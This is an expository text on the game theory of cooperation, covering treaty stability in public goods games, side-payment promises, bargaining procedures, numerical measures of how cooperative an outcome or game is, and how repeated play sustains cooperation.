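With three or more players, a contract can bind some of them and leave others free. In the public goods game of the previous section, players 1 and 2 have 10 each, player 3 has 20, and every unit contributed returns 0.6 to each player. Suppose that the players bound by the contract contribute everything if this raises their joint payoff, while the others contribute nothing because that is best for each of them.

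| Members of the treaty | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 and 2 | 12 | 12 | 32 | 56 |
| 1 and 3 | 18 | 28 | 18 | 64 |
| All three | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Theorists of treaties usually ask whether any member would gain by leaving and whether any outsider would gain by joining. The treaty between the two small players passes both tests. If either left, the other would stop contributing, and the payoff of the one who left would drop from 12 to 10. If player 3 joined, its payoff would drop from 32 to 24. The full treaty fails the first test because player 3 would gain 8 by leaving. The treaty between players 1 and 3 also fails it unless player 1 pays player 3 to stay, since player 3 could get 20 outside it. Without side payments, the players end up with a total of 56 out of a possible 72, and player 3 contributes nothing despite having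 the most to contribute.

A clause that voids the treaty unless everyone signs would change this. Player 3 would then choose between 24 and 20, and the other two between 24 and 10. Signing would again be weakly dominant, for the same reason as in the two-player contract.

However, players 1 and 2 may not want to abide by the clause once player 3 has refused. The void treaty leaves them with 10 each, and they could get 12 each by signing a new one without player 3. If player 3 thinks the chance of a new treaty is more than a third, it expects more from refusing than the 24 it would get from signing. A reliable court doesn't help much, because it would enforce the second treaty as readily as the first.

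Countries that negotiate over pollution cannot rely on a court to enforce their agreements. According to an FAO page on international agreements, an injured country can go to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can force the offender to appear there or to accept a punishment. Agreements between countries must therefore be self-enforcing, so that each country complies because it is in its own interest to do so.

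*Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs* (Tulkens, 1997) describes two schools of thought on international environmental treaties. One expects only small groups of countries to sign, while the other holds that a treaty among all countries can be stable.

Scott Barrett's work belongs to the first school. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded from two models that such treaties can achieve little when many countries share a resource. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, found that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but what counts as small depends on the problem, so that three countries can be too many or 200 few enough.

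A version of the public goods game with identical players shows why the size of a stable treaty can vary so much. If each unit contributed returns m to every player, a group of k players profits from contributing only if k × m is greater than 1. The stable treaty is the smallest group that meets this condition. If one member leaves, contributing becomes unprofitable for the rest, so they stop, and the member who left loses the benefit of their contributions. In any larger treaty, a member can leave and the others will keep contributing.

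In this game, broad treaties are stable when they make little difference. The stable number of members is two when m is 0.6 and 167 when m is 0.006, but those 167 members get back only 1.002 for each unit they contribute. If they were the only players, they would all cooperate and gain 0.2%.

Large treaties can be stable in other models. According to *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements revisited* (Rubio and Ulph, 2006), the stable number of signatories in Barrett's 1994 paper ranges from two to all of the countries, depending on the model's parameters.

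Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, defend the optimistic view. They use the γ-core, which means they assume that once a player leaves, the others act alone. Under this assumption, Player 3 gets 20 rather than 32 by leaving the full treaty, so it has good reason to stay.

They also propose a division in which the treaty refunds each country's cost of cutting pollution and charges countries for the refunds in proportion to the damage one more unit of pollution would do them. In the public goods game, the treaty would refund every contribution and charge each player a third of the total, giving payoffs of 20⅔, 20⅔ and 30⅔.

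The two schools therefore disagree mainly about what the remaining players do after someone leaves. Barrett doubts that they would break up a treaty that still benefits them. Chander and Tulkens rely on Chander's argument that farsighted players would, and add that the pessimists' test "legitimises" free riding by assuming that everyone else tolerates it. They accept that keeping the treaty can be rational when the country that left is unimportant.

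The public goods game shows roughly how much this last point matters. Suppose the remaining pair can break up for some chance of restoring the full treaty, which gives each player 24, and otherwise stays broken up. If player 3 has left, the pair gives up a joint payoff of 24 and gets either 48 or 20, so breaking up raises its expected payoff if the chance of success is above one in seven. If player 1 has left, the pair gives up 36 and gets either 48 or 30, so the chance must be above one in three.

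The threat is more believable against a player whose absence would do a lot of harm. This supports the optimists' case for the largest polluters, but most countries are small, and each could reasonably expect a climate treaty to survive without it.

Chander and Tulkens also object that their opponents' models assume identical countries and so predict only the number of signatories. The objection is fair, but dropping the assumption is not enough to restore full cooperation. The players in the public goods game are unequal, and the two small ones still form a stable treaty without the third.

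### Promised side payments

A player might also pay the other to cooperate. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, show that this kind of bargaining can fail to produce an efficient outcome even when it costs nothing and everyone is fully informed. Many economists expect it to succeed under those conditions, an idea that goes back to Ronald Coase's 1960 work on harms such as pollution. In Jackson and Wilkie's model, the players first announce binding promises to pay one another, with amounts that can depend on anyone's actions, and then play the game.

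At first the idea looks promising. In the standard example, a player gains 2 by defecting on a cooperator. Suppose each player promises to pay the other 2 for cooperating. The payoffs become:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now weakly dominant for both, and when both cooperate the payments cancel out. But Row can do better by offering Column slightly more than 1 for cooperating and also promising to hand back Column's payment of 2 if Row cooperates. The second promise cancels Column's offer, so Row will defect. Column expects this and still cooperates, because cooperating yields slightly more than 1 and defecting yields exactly 1. Row ends with nearly 4.

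Column could do the same to Row. Jackson and Wilkie define a player's solo payoff as the most the player could get if nobody else made promises. They prove that in any equilibrium of a two-player game where the players make definite promises and then choose definite actions, each player gets at least their solo payoff, because each can always cancel the other's promises and substitute better ones. In the standard example, the solo payoffs are 4 each, but the players can never earn more than 6 between them. So there is no equilibrium with definite promises, and the players can only randomise over what to offer.

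This failure depends on the size of T. A player can buy the other's cooperation for P − S, the loss from cooperating with a defector, and then defect for a net payoff of T − (P − S). This exceeds R whenever T − R, the gain from defecting on a cooperator, exceeds P − S. In the standard example, T − R is 2 and P − S is 1.

Jackson and Wilkie also discuss a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4 and the other payoffs as in the standard example. This is the game of the two caps from the first section. In this game, both figures are 1, the solo payoff is 3, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Promises of payment can support cooperation here but not in the standard example, although cooperative theory treats the two games alike.

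Side payments can even do harm. In another example, the original game has an equilibrium that gives each player 2, the highest total available. That equilibrium disappears once the players can promise side payments, because either could offer the other a small payment to bring about an outcome worth 3 to the payer and almost nothing to the other.

Earlier economists had reached more favorable results by restricting which promises players could make. If players may only reward the other's cooperation, Row cannot cancel Column's offer, and the payments of 2 remain in place. Courts sometimes impose a similar restriction by refusing to enforce a promise for which the other side did nothing in return. Jackson and Wilkie doubt that this would help much, because a player could get nearly the same effect by making the promise depend slightly on the other's action.

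Adding a third player makes a commitment to cooperate much harder to undo. A player can commit by promising to pay each of the others a ruinous sum, M, for defecting. With two players, the other can undo the commitment by promising to give M back. With three, a player who wanted to undo it would have to pay 2M but would have received only M.

Jackson and Wilkie prove that with three or more players, promises can support any outcome that leaves everyone at least as well off as some equilibrium of the original game. Full contribution in the public goods game qualifies because each player gets 24, compared with 10, 10 and 20 in equilibrium. Two players can get the same benefit by bringing in an outsider to hold their deposits. The result assumes that each player acts alone. In a group of three, two players could still join forces to undo the third's commitment.

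In *Preplay Contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (1999), Andreoni and Varian tested the restricted kind of promise. Before playing, each subject could offer to pay the other for cooperating. The theory predicts full cooperation. The offers increased cooperation, but it stayed well below that level. Andreoni and Varian also found signs that a taste for cooperation and for equal payoffs affected how subjects responded to the incentives.

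In *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2007) used games in which suitable payments turn the dilemma into a coordination problem, with both mutual cooperation and mutual defection as equilibria. Cooperation was much more common when subjects could promise payments. It was most common when the two payments were identical, although unequal payments could also make cooperation an equilibrium. Payments also increased cooperation when the experimenters imposed them, which suggests that much of the effect came from the incentives themselves, and not just from the goodwill that an offer might signal.

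In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four social dilemmas. They scored the models' payoffs on a scale from 0%, the payoff if all defected, to 100%, the payoff if all cooperated. The average score rose from 7% to 80% when the models could agree on contracts for payments between them.

### Bargaining procedures

A contract or treaty settles what the players will do, but they may still have to bargain over the gains. Theorists in the Nash programme have designed bargaining procedures whose equilibria produce divisions from cooperative theory, such as the Shapley value.

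Serrano describes a bargaining procedure by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell. Its simplest version can be applied to the lopsided Prisoner's Dilemma, where player 1 can secure 1 alone, player 2 can secure 3 alone, and the two together can get 10. One player, chosen at random, proposes a division. If the other accepts, the division takes effect; otherwise, the proposer gets nothing and the other player gets what they can secure alone.

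Player 1 therefore offers 3 to player 2 and keeps 7, while player 2 offers 1 to player 1 and keeps 9. Each is equally likely to propose, so player 1 expects 4 and player 2 expects 6, which are their Shapley values.

With three players, if anyone refuses a proposal, the proposer leaves and the other two keep bargaining. In the public goods game, players 1 and 2 would expect 12 each without player 3, so player 3 offers them that and keeps 48. When player 1 proposes, player 2 could expect 13 and player 3 could expect 23 from bargaining without player 1, so player 1 offers them those amounts and keeps 36. When player 2 proposes, the split is the same with players 1 and 2 swapped. The average payoffs over the three possible proposers are 20⅓, 20⅓ and 31⅓, which is again the Shapley value.

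Payoffs in the simple version depend heavily on who proposes. In the full version, a proposer whose offer is refused stays with a probability set in advance, and the bargaining then starts again. The expected payoffs don't change, but the proposer's advantage shrinks. If the probability of staying is 90%, player 1 in the lopsided dilemma gets 4.3 as proposer and 3.7 otherwise, instead of 7 and 1. Hart and Mas-Colell's result covers equilibria in which players ignore the history of earlier offers. In a variant by David Pérez-Castrillo and David Wettstein, the players bid for the right to propose instead of being chosen at random.

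The core needs a different procedure because it usually contains many divisions, some of them very unequal. A fixed order of moves would tend to favour whoever went first and produce only some of these divisions. Motty Perry and Philip Reny instead let any player propose a coalition and a division for it at any time. If all the coalition's members accept, they leave with their payoffs. If a proposal for the whole group lies outside the core, some coalition can do better, so one of its members has a reason to make a counterproposal. When the core of the game and of every smaller game within it is non-empty, equilibria in which players ignore history produce all the divisions in the core and no others.

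Serrano designed a procedure in which a randomly chosen broker names a price for each player's share in the venture. The other players either sell to the broker or buy the shares they want at those prices. In equilibrium, the broker sets prices that match their favorite division in the core. Any other prices would either leave the broker with less or let someone else profit by buying a coalition's shares.

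These results show that selfish players could arrive at the Shapley value and the core through offers and refusals. But the outcome depends heavily on the rules of each procedure. If player 1 in the lopsided dilemma always made the only proposal, the division would be 7 and 3 every time. The procedures also assume that a proposal binds everyone who accepts it, so they still depend on outside enforcement.

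Laboratory subjects do not follow the theory very closely either. In *An Experiment on the Nash Program*, Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2023) compared Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure with one by Eyal Winter, in which players take turns stating how much they demand for joining a coalition. In theory, both procedures lead everyone to cooperate and give each player the Shapley value on average. Subjects were better at reaching an efficient agreement when they made offers under Hart and Mas-Colell's rules. But when all of them joined together under Winter's rules, their shares better reflected the power each player's position gave them.

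## Measuring how cooperative an outcome is in a one-shot game

Players in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma sometimes both cooperate without a binding contract. The word "cooperative" fits that outcome but is little help with finer comparisons, such as whether resisting a large temptation takes more cooperation than resisting a small one. Theorists have proposed several numerical measures. One rates outcomes, two rate a single player's act, and one rates the game itself before anyone has moved, so it is easy to mistakenly compare numbers that measure different things.

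### Outcomes: the α score

Rong and Halpern start from a benchmark for each player, the highest payoff that player can get when the opponent plays a best response to the player's strategy. In the standard example, Column's best response is to defect whatever Row does, so Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row's benchmark is therefore 1, and so is Column's.

An outcome's α score is the largest α for which every player gets at least α more than their benchmark. To find it, subtract each player's benchmark from that player's payoff and take the smallest difference:

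- If both cooperate, each gets 3 − 1 = 2 more than the benchmark, so the score is 2.
- If both defect, each gets exactly the benchmark, so the score is 0.
- If only one defects, the defector is 4 above the benchmark and the cooperator is 1 below it, so the score is −1.

Randomised play can have a score too. If both players cooperate with probability one half, each expects 2.25, and the score is 1.25.

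Rong and Halpern call an outcome a perfect cooperative equilibrium if its score is at least 0. Mutual defection meets this condition, so the term also covers outcomes that are not cooperative.

No Nash equilibrium can score above 0. In an equilibrium, Column plays a best response to Row's strategy, so Row's payoff can't exceed the benchmark, which is the highest payoff Row could get against a best-responding Column. The same holds for Column, so neither difference is positive. An outcome with a positive score therefore gives every player at least that much more than any equilibrium would, and at least one player could gain by switching strategies.

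An equilibrium can score well below 0. In the game of war and peace from the first section, a country that chooses peace can expect peace in return, so each country's benchmark is 4. Mutual war gives each country 2, so it scores −2. Mutual peace scores 0, the same as mutual defection in the standard example, even though it is the best outcome for both countries. This is because the score measures gains beyond what self-interested replies would give the players, and in this game those replies are enough to keep the peace.

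The score works better as a description of outcomes than as a reason for choosing them. Rong and Halpern argue that players have a reason to play their part in an outcome with a positive score because a player who defects on a cooperator may expect the other to start best-responding, after which neither can hope for more than the benchmark. But Rong and Halpern admit that a one-shot game has no later rounds. The argument can also rest on beliefs. If Row thinks that Column would somehow respond to a switch, defecting seems to lead to 1 instead of 5. But the players move at the same time, so Column cannot respond.

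#### The highest score in a game

Rong and Halpern are most interested in the outcome with the highest score, which they call a maximum perfect cooperative equilibrium. They prove that every finite game has one. The score changes continuously as the players adjust their probabilities, and the set of possible probabilities is closed and bounded, so the score must reach a maximum. They also show that at least one outcome with the maximum score is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no Pareto improvement on it is possible.

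In the standard example, only mutual cooperation reaches the maximum. The payoffs never sum to more than 6, so the worse-off player can't get more than 3.

The highest score can be negative. Suppose two players each ask for a number of cents. Each gets what they asked for if the requests sum to at most 100, and nothing otherwise. Each could get 100 against a best-responding opponent, so both benchmarks are 100. The equal split has the highest score, −50. Every way of dividing the dollar is a Nash equilibrium, so here the score selects a fair outcome from many equilibria.

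The Traveler's Dilemma is a sharper test. An airline has damaged two identical suitcases, and each owner may claim any whole number of dollars from $2 to $100. The airline pays equal claims in full. If the claims differ, it pays both owners the lower claim, plus $2 for the owner who made it and minus $2 for the other. Each owner wants to undercut the other by a dollar, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim $2.

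The benchmark is nevertheless very high. A traveller who claims 100 half of the time, and 99, 98 or 97 a sixth of the time each, gives the other good reason to claim 99. If the other does so, the first traveller expects about $98.17. Rong and Halpern show that the benchmark is between that amount and $99. Two claims of 100 therefore get the highest score in the game, at least 1, while the equilibrium scores about −96 or lower.

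With three or more players, a player's opponents have no single best response, because each opponent's best choice depends on what the others do. Rong and Halpern instead assume that the opponents play some Nash equilibrium among themselves. In the public goods game with endowments of 10, 10 and 20, the opponents contribute nothing no matter what the player does, so the benchmarks are 10, 10 and 20. Full contribution gives the players 14, 14 and 4 more than their benchmarks, so it scores 4, the smallest of the three gains.

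A higher score is possible if every player contributes 10. Each then receives 18 from the project, and player 3 also keeps 10, so the payoffs are 18, 18 and 28. Each payoff is 8 above that player's benchmark, so the score doubles to 8, although the total payoff falls from 72 to 64. Because the α score depends only on the smallest gain, it mixes cooperation with fairness, and the two can favor different outcomes.

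If two players can agree on enforceable side payments, Rong and Halpern's formula for the maximum version is the same as the one for the Shapley value, a division from cooperative theory. It therefore also matches the coco value in any Prisoner's Dilemma.

The maximum version with side payments can differ from the coco value in other games. Suppose that only player 2 has a choice, either payoffs of 3 for player 1 and 2 for player 2, or payoffs of 1 for player 1 and 0 for player 2. The coco value gives player 1 3 and player 2 2, but the maximum version gives player 1 2 and player 2 3, because player 2 could hold player 1 down to 1.

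#### What the score leaves out

Adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't affect the score, because the benchmarks rise too. But doubling every payoff doubles the score. Mutual cooperation then scores 4 instead of 2, even though only the units have changed. Scores from two games are comparable only if the payoffs are in the same units.

A more serious limitation is that T and S have no effect on the score of mutual cooperation. In any Prisoner's Dilemma the benchmark is P, so mutual cooperation scores R − P. If R and P are the same in two games, players who each pass up a gain of 2 by cooperating in one get the same score as players who each pass up a gain of 200 in the other.

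### Acts: defection and helpfulness

Alex Turner's *What counts as defection?* (2020) uses a definition of defection that Michael Dennis proposed. Given a strategy for each player and a weight for each player's payoff, a player defects if they switch to another action that raises their own payoff and lowers the weighted total of everyone's payoffs.

With equal weights, a player in the standard example who switches from mutual cooperation gains 2 while the total falls from 6 to 5, so the switch is a defection. If the other player is already defecting, a cooperator who switches gains 1 and the total falls from 5 to 2. This is also a defection, although it looks more like self-defence.

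Neither player can gain by switching from mutual defection, so neither can meet the first condition. The same is true in every Nash equilibrium, by definition. This is awkward because both players are already choosing the action called "defect", yet no switch counts as defection when mutual defection is the starting point. The test applies only to changes from a given starting point, not to the starting point itself.

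*What counts as defection?* defines cooperation as keeping to a set of strategies even though some player has an opportunity for defection. Mutual cooperation meets this definition, and so does one-sided defection if the cooperator keeps to their strategy, though most people would say that only one of those two players is cooperating.

The test separates social dilemmas from games of pure conflict or pure common interest. If the payoffs always sum to the same amount, nobody can lower the equally weighted total. If all players always get the same payoff, nobody can gain while the total falls. So neither kind of game has an opportunity for defection, but every Prisoner's Dilemma has one. If T were 7 in the standard example, switching from mutual cooperation would raise the total from 6 to 7 and so would not count as defection. But the remaining cooperator could then gain 1 by switching too,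 and the total would fall from 7 to 2.

#### Choosing the weights

The choice of weights is free, and it can change whether a move counts as a defection. When Row defects on a cooperator, Row gains 2 and Column loses 3. If Row's payoff has a weight of 1, the weighted total falls only if Column's weight is more than two thirds. If Column's weight is one half, Row's switch raises the weighted total from 4.5 to 5, so it doesn't count as a defection. The same switch by Column still would, because Column's gain of 2 would count for only 1, while Row's loss of 3 would count in full.

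*What counts as defection?* suggests that the weights could represent a social agreement or the result of bargaining, but leaves the choice to the user. Equal weights are a natural default, but using them still requires assuming that one unit of payoff means the same for both players, which Nash equilibrium does not require. Doubling only Row's payoffs has the same effect on the test as doubling Row's weight.

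Fear, as well as greed, can lead to defection in this sense. In the game of war and peace, suppose a country believes that its neighbour will choose peace with probability p. Its expected payoff is 4p from peace and 2 + p from war, so war is better for it if p is below two thirds. War also lowers the two countries' expected total, from 3 + 5p to 4 − p, if p is above one sixth. War therefore counts as a defection when p is between one sixth and two thirds, even though the country would prefer mutual peace and attacks only because it doubts its neighbour.

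#### Kosoy's index

Vanessa Kosoy proposed an index of how well one player's choice serves the other. Hold Row's strategy fixed and find the lowest and highest payoffs that Column could give Row. The index for Column is

(Row's actual payoff − the lowest) / (the highest − the lowest).

It runs from 0, when Column has done the worst possible for Row, to 1, when Column has done the best possible.

In the standard example, Column can give Row 0 or 3 if Row cooperates, and 1 or 5 if Row defects. In both cases, Column's index is 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Both players have an index of 1 under mutual cooperation and 0 under mutual defection. When only one defects, the cooperator has an index of 1 and the defector 0. In any Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates with probability q has an index of q.

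The index is more informative when players have more than two actions. In the public goods game, it can compare what player 3 does for player 1 with what player 3 could have done. If player 3 contributes 10 out of 20, the index is one half. Player 1 gets an index of 1 for contributing the same amount, because player 1 has only 10 to give.

Unlike the α score, the index does not change when payoffs are expressed in different units. This holds even if only Row's payoffs are rescaled, so the index does not require comparing the two players' payoffs.

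The main objection is that the index scores actions, not motives. The formula doesn't include Column's own payoffs, so a country that answers peace with peace scores 1, although it is only doing what is best for itself. A player who gives up 1 unit of payoff to help the other also scores 1, as does one who gives up 1,000 or one who helps by mistake. We could add an assumption about motives, for example that Column always best-responds. The index would then be 0 in the standard example, and 1 in the game of war and peace if Row chose peace. These values show where self-interest leads in each game, but not how Column would behave if helping lowered its own payoff.

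The index is also undefined when Column can't affect Row's payoff. This happens in the equilibrium of matching pennies, a game in which each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they don't. Row shows each side half of the time, so Row's expected payoff is the same whatever Column does, and Column could equally well be called perfectly helpful or perfectly unhelpful.

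### Games: the selfishness level

The test for defection uses only the signs of the gain and the group loss. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) divide the gain by the group loss to find how much players would have to care about the group for a social optimum to become a Nash equilibrium.

To find a game's selfishness level, we add the same multiple, a, of the total payoff to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest a that makes some social optimum an equilibrium. (Its usual symbol is α, but it is unrelated to the α score.) In the standard example, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 + 6a by cooperating and 5 + 5a by defecting. Cooperating is at least as good once a reaches 2, so the selfishness level is 2.

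Dividing the gain from defecting by the group's loss gives the same figure, 2/1. Apt and Schäfer call this ratio the appeal factor of a switch. They prove that the selfishness level, when finite, is the highest appeal factor among the profitable switches away from a social optimum. If there are several optima, the selfishness level is the lowest of their highest appeal factors, excluding any optimum from which a player could gain by moving alone to another. For a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation is the only social optimum, the selfishness level is (T − R)/(2R − T − S).

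#### Weights on the other player's payoff

A selfishness level of 2 requires less concern for the other player than it suggests, because the group total includes the player's own payoff. With a = 2, each player maximises three times their own payoff plus twice the other's, which leads to the same choices as putting a weight of 2/3 on the other's payoff. In general the weight is a/(1 + a). Direct calculation gives the same threshold, since 3 + 3w is at least 5 once w reaches 2/3. Row's defection also stopped being a defection in Turner's test at this weight.

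Apt and Schäfer compare four ways of writing such preferences. The threshold for the standard example is 2, 4/5, 2/3 or 2/5, depending on the formula, although all four describe the same players. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

A related measure in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) is the largest share of their own payoffs that players can keep while still resolving the dilemma. If each player in the standard example keeps a share s and gives the rest to the other, defecting on a cooperator yields 5s and mutual cooperation still yields 3, so each can keep up to 3/5. With more players, the largest share can depend on who receives the transfers. In one three-player dilemma, the players can keep 3/5 if they share evenly with everyone, but 3/4 if they choose the recipients well.

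As both players give more weight to each other's payoffs, the equilibrium can shift from mutual defection to one player exploiting the other before it reaches mutual cooperation. Against a defector, a player who puts weight w on the other's payoff gets 5w by cooperating and 1 + w by defecting, so cooperating is better once w is above 1/4. Against a cooperator, defecting is better until w reaches 2/3. When both weights are between these values, each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does, so in the only equilibria without randomising, one defects and the other cooperates.

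Unequal altruism can have the same result. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) analyses a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player can give a different weight to the other's payoff. In the standard example, a player with a weight above 2/3 cooperates whatever the other does, while a purely selfish partner defects. Mutual cooperation requires both players to have a weight of at least 2/3.

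Economists had used weights like these to study competition between firms. Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot introduced a "coefficient of cooperation" in 1973. In a common version, each firm maximises its own profit plus the coefficient times the average profit of its rivals. In the earlier market, where two firms with no costs face a price of 12 minus their combined output, a coefficient of c leads each firm to produce 12/(3 + c). A coefficient of 0 gives the ordinary competitive output of 4 each, and a coefficient of 1 gives 3 each, which together equal the monopoly output. At −1, each firm maximises the difference between its own profit and its rival's, so they produce 6 each and the price falls to zero.

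*A Note on the Equivalence of the Conjectural Variations Solution* (Escrihuela-Villar, 2015) shows that beliefs can produce the same outputs as concern for rivals. Suppose a firm cares only about its own profit but expects its rival to add half a unit of output for every unit it adds. It will hold back as much as a firm with a coefficient of one half. Someone who observed only the outputs could not tell which explanation was right, so an estimated coefficient is weak evidence that a firm cares about its rivals.

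#### Larger groups

Apt and Schäfer also apply their measure to public goods. In the earlier three-player game, the project multiplies contributions by 1.8. If the players instead have equal endowments, withholding one unit raises a player's own payoff by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and lowers the group's total payoff by 1.8 − 1 = 0.8. The selfishness level is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, equivalent to a weight of 1/3 on every other player's payoff. For n players and a multiplier m between 1 and n, the selfishness level is (1 − m/n)/(m − 1).

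The formula doesn't include the endowments, so the level is also 0.5 when player 3 has 20 and the others have 10, although player 3 gains much less from full contribution. The α score reflects this difference.

Larger groups can make cooperation harder or easier to sustain, depending on the game. In the public goods game with the multiplier fixed at 1.8, each contributor's own return shrinks as the group grows, so cooperation becomes harder to sustain, and the selfishness level rises from 0.5 with three players to about 1.23 with a hundred. Apt and Schäfer contrast this with a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises every other player's by 2. There the level falls from 1 with two players to 1/17 with ten, because each added player is one more person who benefits when someone cooperates.

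#### The price of anarchy

Computer scientists more often use the price of anarchy, the total payoff at the social optimum divided by the total in the worst Nash equilibrium. In the standard example this is 6/2 = 3. It measures how much the players lose in equilibrium, while the selfishness level measures how much they would have to care about the group for the social optimum to be an equilibrium.

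The price of anarchy and the selfishness level can differ widely. In the Traveler's Dilemma, the price of anarchy is 200/4 = 50. But a player who claims 99 when the other claims 100 gains only 1 and lowers their total payoff by 2, so the selfishness level is 0.5. The players lose almost all of the optimal total in equilibrium, yet a modest concern for each other would be enough to make the optimum an equilibrium. Apt and Schäfer prove that any positive selfishness level can occur together with any ratio above 1 between the optimum and the best equilibrium.

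The price of anarchy also depends on where zero is set on the payoff scale. If every payoff in the standard example rises by 1, the totals become 8 and 4, and the price of anarchy falls from 3 to 2, even though nothing about the players' choices has changed. The selfishness level remains 2, because the gain and the group loss are the same as before. A ratio makes sense for payoffs such as profits or travel times, where zero has a clear meaning, but not for payoffs that only represent preferences.

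#### Limits of the selfishness level

The selfishness level measures how willing to cooperate the players would need to be. It depends only on the payoffs, so it doesn't measure how willing they actually are. Apt and Schäfer's description of it as a measure of the players' willingness to cooperate is therefore misleading.

The level can also change sharply when T is close to the point at which mutual cooperation stops being the social optimum. If T in the standard example were 5.9, the gain from defecting would be 2.9 and the group loss only 0.1, so the level would be 29. If T were 7, the level would be only 0.2, because the social optimum would then be for one player to defect while the other cooperates, and 0.2 is the minimum needed to keep the other player cooperating. A low level therefore doesn't mean that the players can easily reach an outcome most people would call cooperative.

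In some games the level is infinite because no finite a gets the players exactly to the optimum, even though they can come very close. The two firms in the market above are an example. Any finite a corresponds to a coefficient of cooperation a/(1 + a), which is less than 1, so the firms always produce more than the monopoly output. Yet with a = 1 they already earn about 98% of the monopoly profit.

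The definition also requires only that a social optimum be one of the equilibria. The game of war and peace has a selfishness level of 0 because mutual peace is already an equilibrium, even though mutual war is one too. Apt and Schäfer considered requiring every equilibrium to be optimal and found that this often makes the level infinite, as it would here. A country that unilaterally chose peace during a war would lower the total payoff from 4 to 3, so it would not do so even with complete concern for the group.

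Finally, the level depends on adding up different people's payoffs. If Row's payoffs alone double in the standard example, Row defecting on Column becomes the social optimum, with a total of 10, and the level drops from 2 to 1/7. Using a measure of welfare other than the sum also changes the result. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) has players weigh the logarithms of payoffs, which makes a loss count for more when it falls on someone who has little. Logarithms require positive payoffs, so suppose every payoff in the standard example rises by 1. Mutual cooperation then becomes an equilibrium at a weight of only 0.29 on the other player, compared with 2/3 without logarithms. If the payoffs rise by another 1, the threshold becomes 0.37, so the result again depends on the choice of zero point.

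### The same games under each measure

The game of the two caps is the standard example with T lowered from 5 to 4. Comparing the two games shows which measures depend on the temptation to defect.

| Measure | What it rates | Standard example (T = 5) | Two caps (T = 4) | Every payoff doubled | 1 added to every payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α score | An outcome | 2 if both cooperate, −1 if one does, 0 if neither does | Same | Doubles | Unchanged |
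| Test for defection, equal weights | A switch by one player | Defecting on a cooperator counts: gain 2, group loss 1 | Counts: gain 1, group loss 2 | Same verdict | Same verdict |
| Kosoy's index | One player's act | 1 for cooperating, 0 for defecting | Same | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Selfishness level | A game | 2 | 0.5 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Price of anarchy | A game | 3 | 3 | Unchanged | Falls to 2 in both games |

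Only the selfishness level gives a different value for the two games. It is four times as high in the standard example, because the gain from defecting is twice as large and the group loss is half as large. The α score is the better choice for comparing outcomes within one game if one also wants to penalise unfair outcomes. Kosoy's index suits questions about what one player did for another.

A game can also be rated from its whole payoff table, without reference to a particular optimum or equilibrium. *An Index of Competitiveness and Cooperativeness for Normal-Form Games* (Demuynck, Seel and Tran, 2022) splits a game into a zero-sum part and a common-interest part, as the coco value does, and rates the game by its distance from each.

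Demuynck and colleagues show how their index differs from the coco value using games that all have a coco value of 95 for player 1 and 145 for player 2. In one game, player 2 gets exactly 50 more than player 1 in every cell, so both players always want the same thing. In another, one player gets 350 and the other −150 in half of the cells, and the advantage is reversed in the rest. The average of their payoffs varies only between 80 and 120, so this game is almost pure conflict. An arbitrator would divide the proceeds the same way in both games, but the players would have very different reasons to cooperate.

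## How repeated play makes cooperation an equilibrium

When two players expect to meet again, defecting now can leave them worse off later, so they may have a reason to cooperate even if no court will enforce their promises and neither cares about the other. Nash noticed this in the early 1950s, in comments on a draft of Flood's report about the 100-round experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from games in which another round is always possible, and described an equilibrium strategy for the second kind that game theorists now call Grim. A Grim player cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever.

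In the usual model, two players play a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, see each other's actions, and then play another round with probability δ. The game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is 2 rounds if δ is 1/2 and 10 if δ is 0.9. Because the game may end first, a payoff one round ahead is worth δ times its face value, and a payoff two rounds ahead is worth δ² times its face value. Impatience reduces the value of future payoffs in the same way, so δ also serves as a discount factor. A complete repeated game against one partner is called a supergame.

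### When Grim sustains cooperation

Suppose Column plays Grim in the standard example. If Row defects, Column will defect in every later round, and Row can then get no more than 1 per round.

| Row's plan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Each later round | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep cooperating | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3/(1 − δ) |
| Defect from the start | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 + δ/(1 − δ) |

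By defecting, Row gains 2 immediately but loses 2 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so cooperating is at least as good when 2δ/(1 − δ) is at least 2, that is, when δ is at least 1/2. If δ is 3/4, Row expects 12 from cooperating and 8 from defecting. If δ is 1/4, Row expects 4 from cooperating and 5⅓ from defecting. Row can't do better by waiting a few rounds before defecting, because the expected future is the same in every round.

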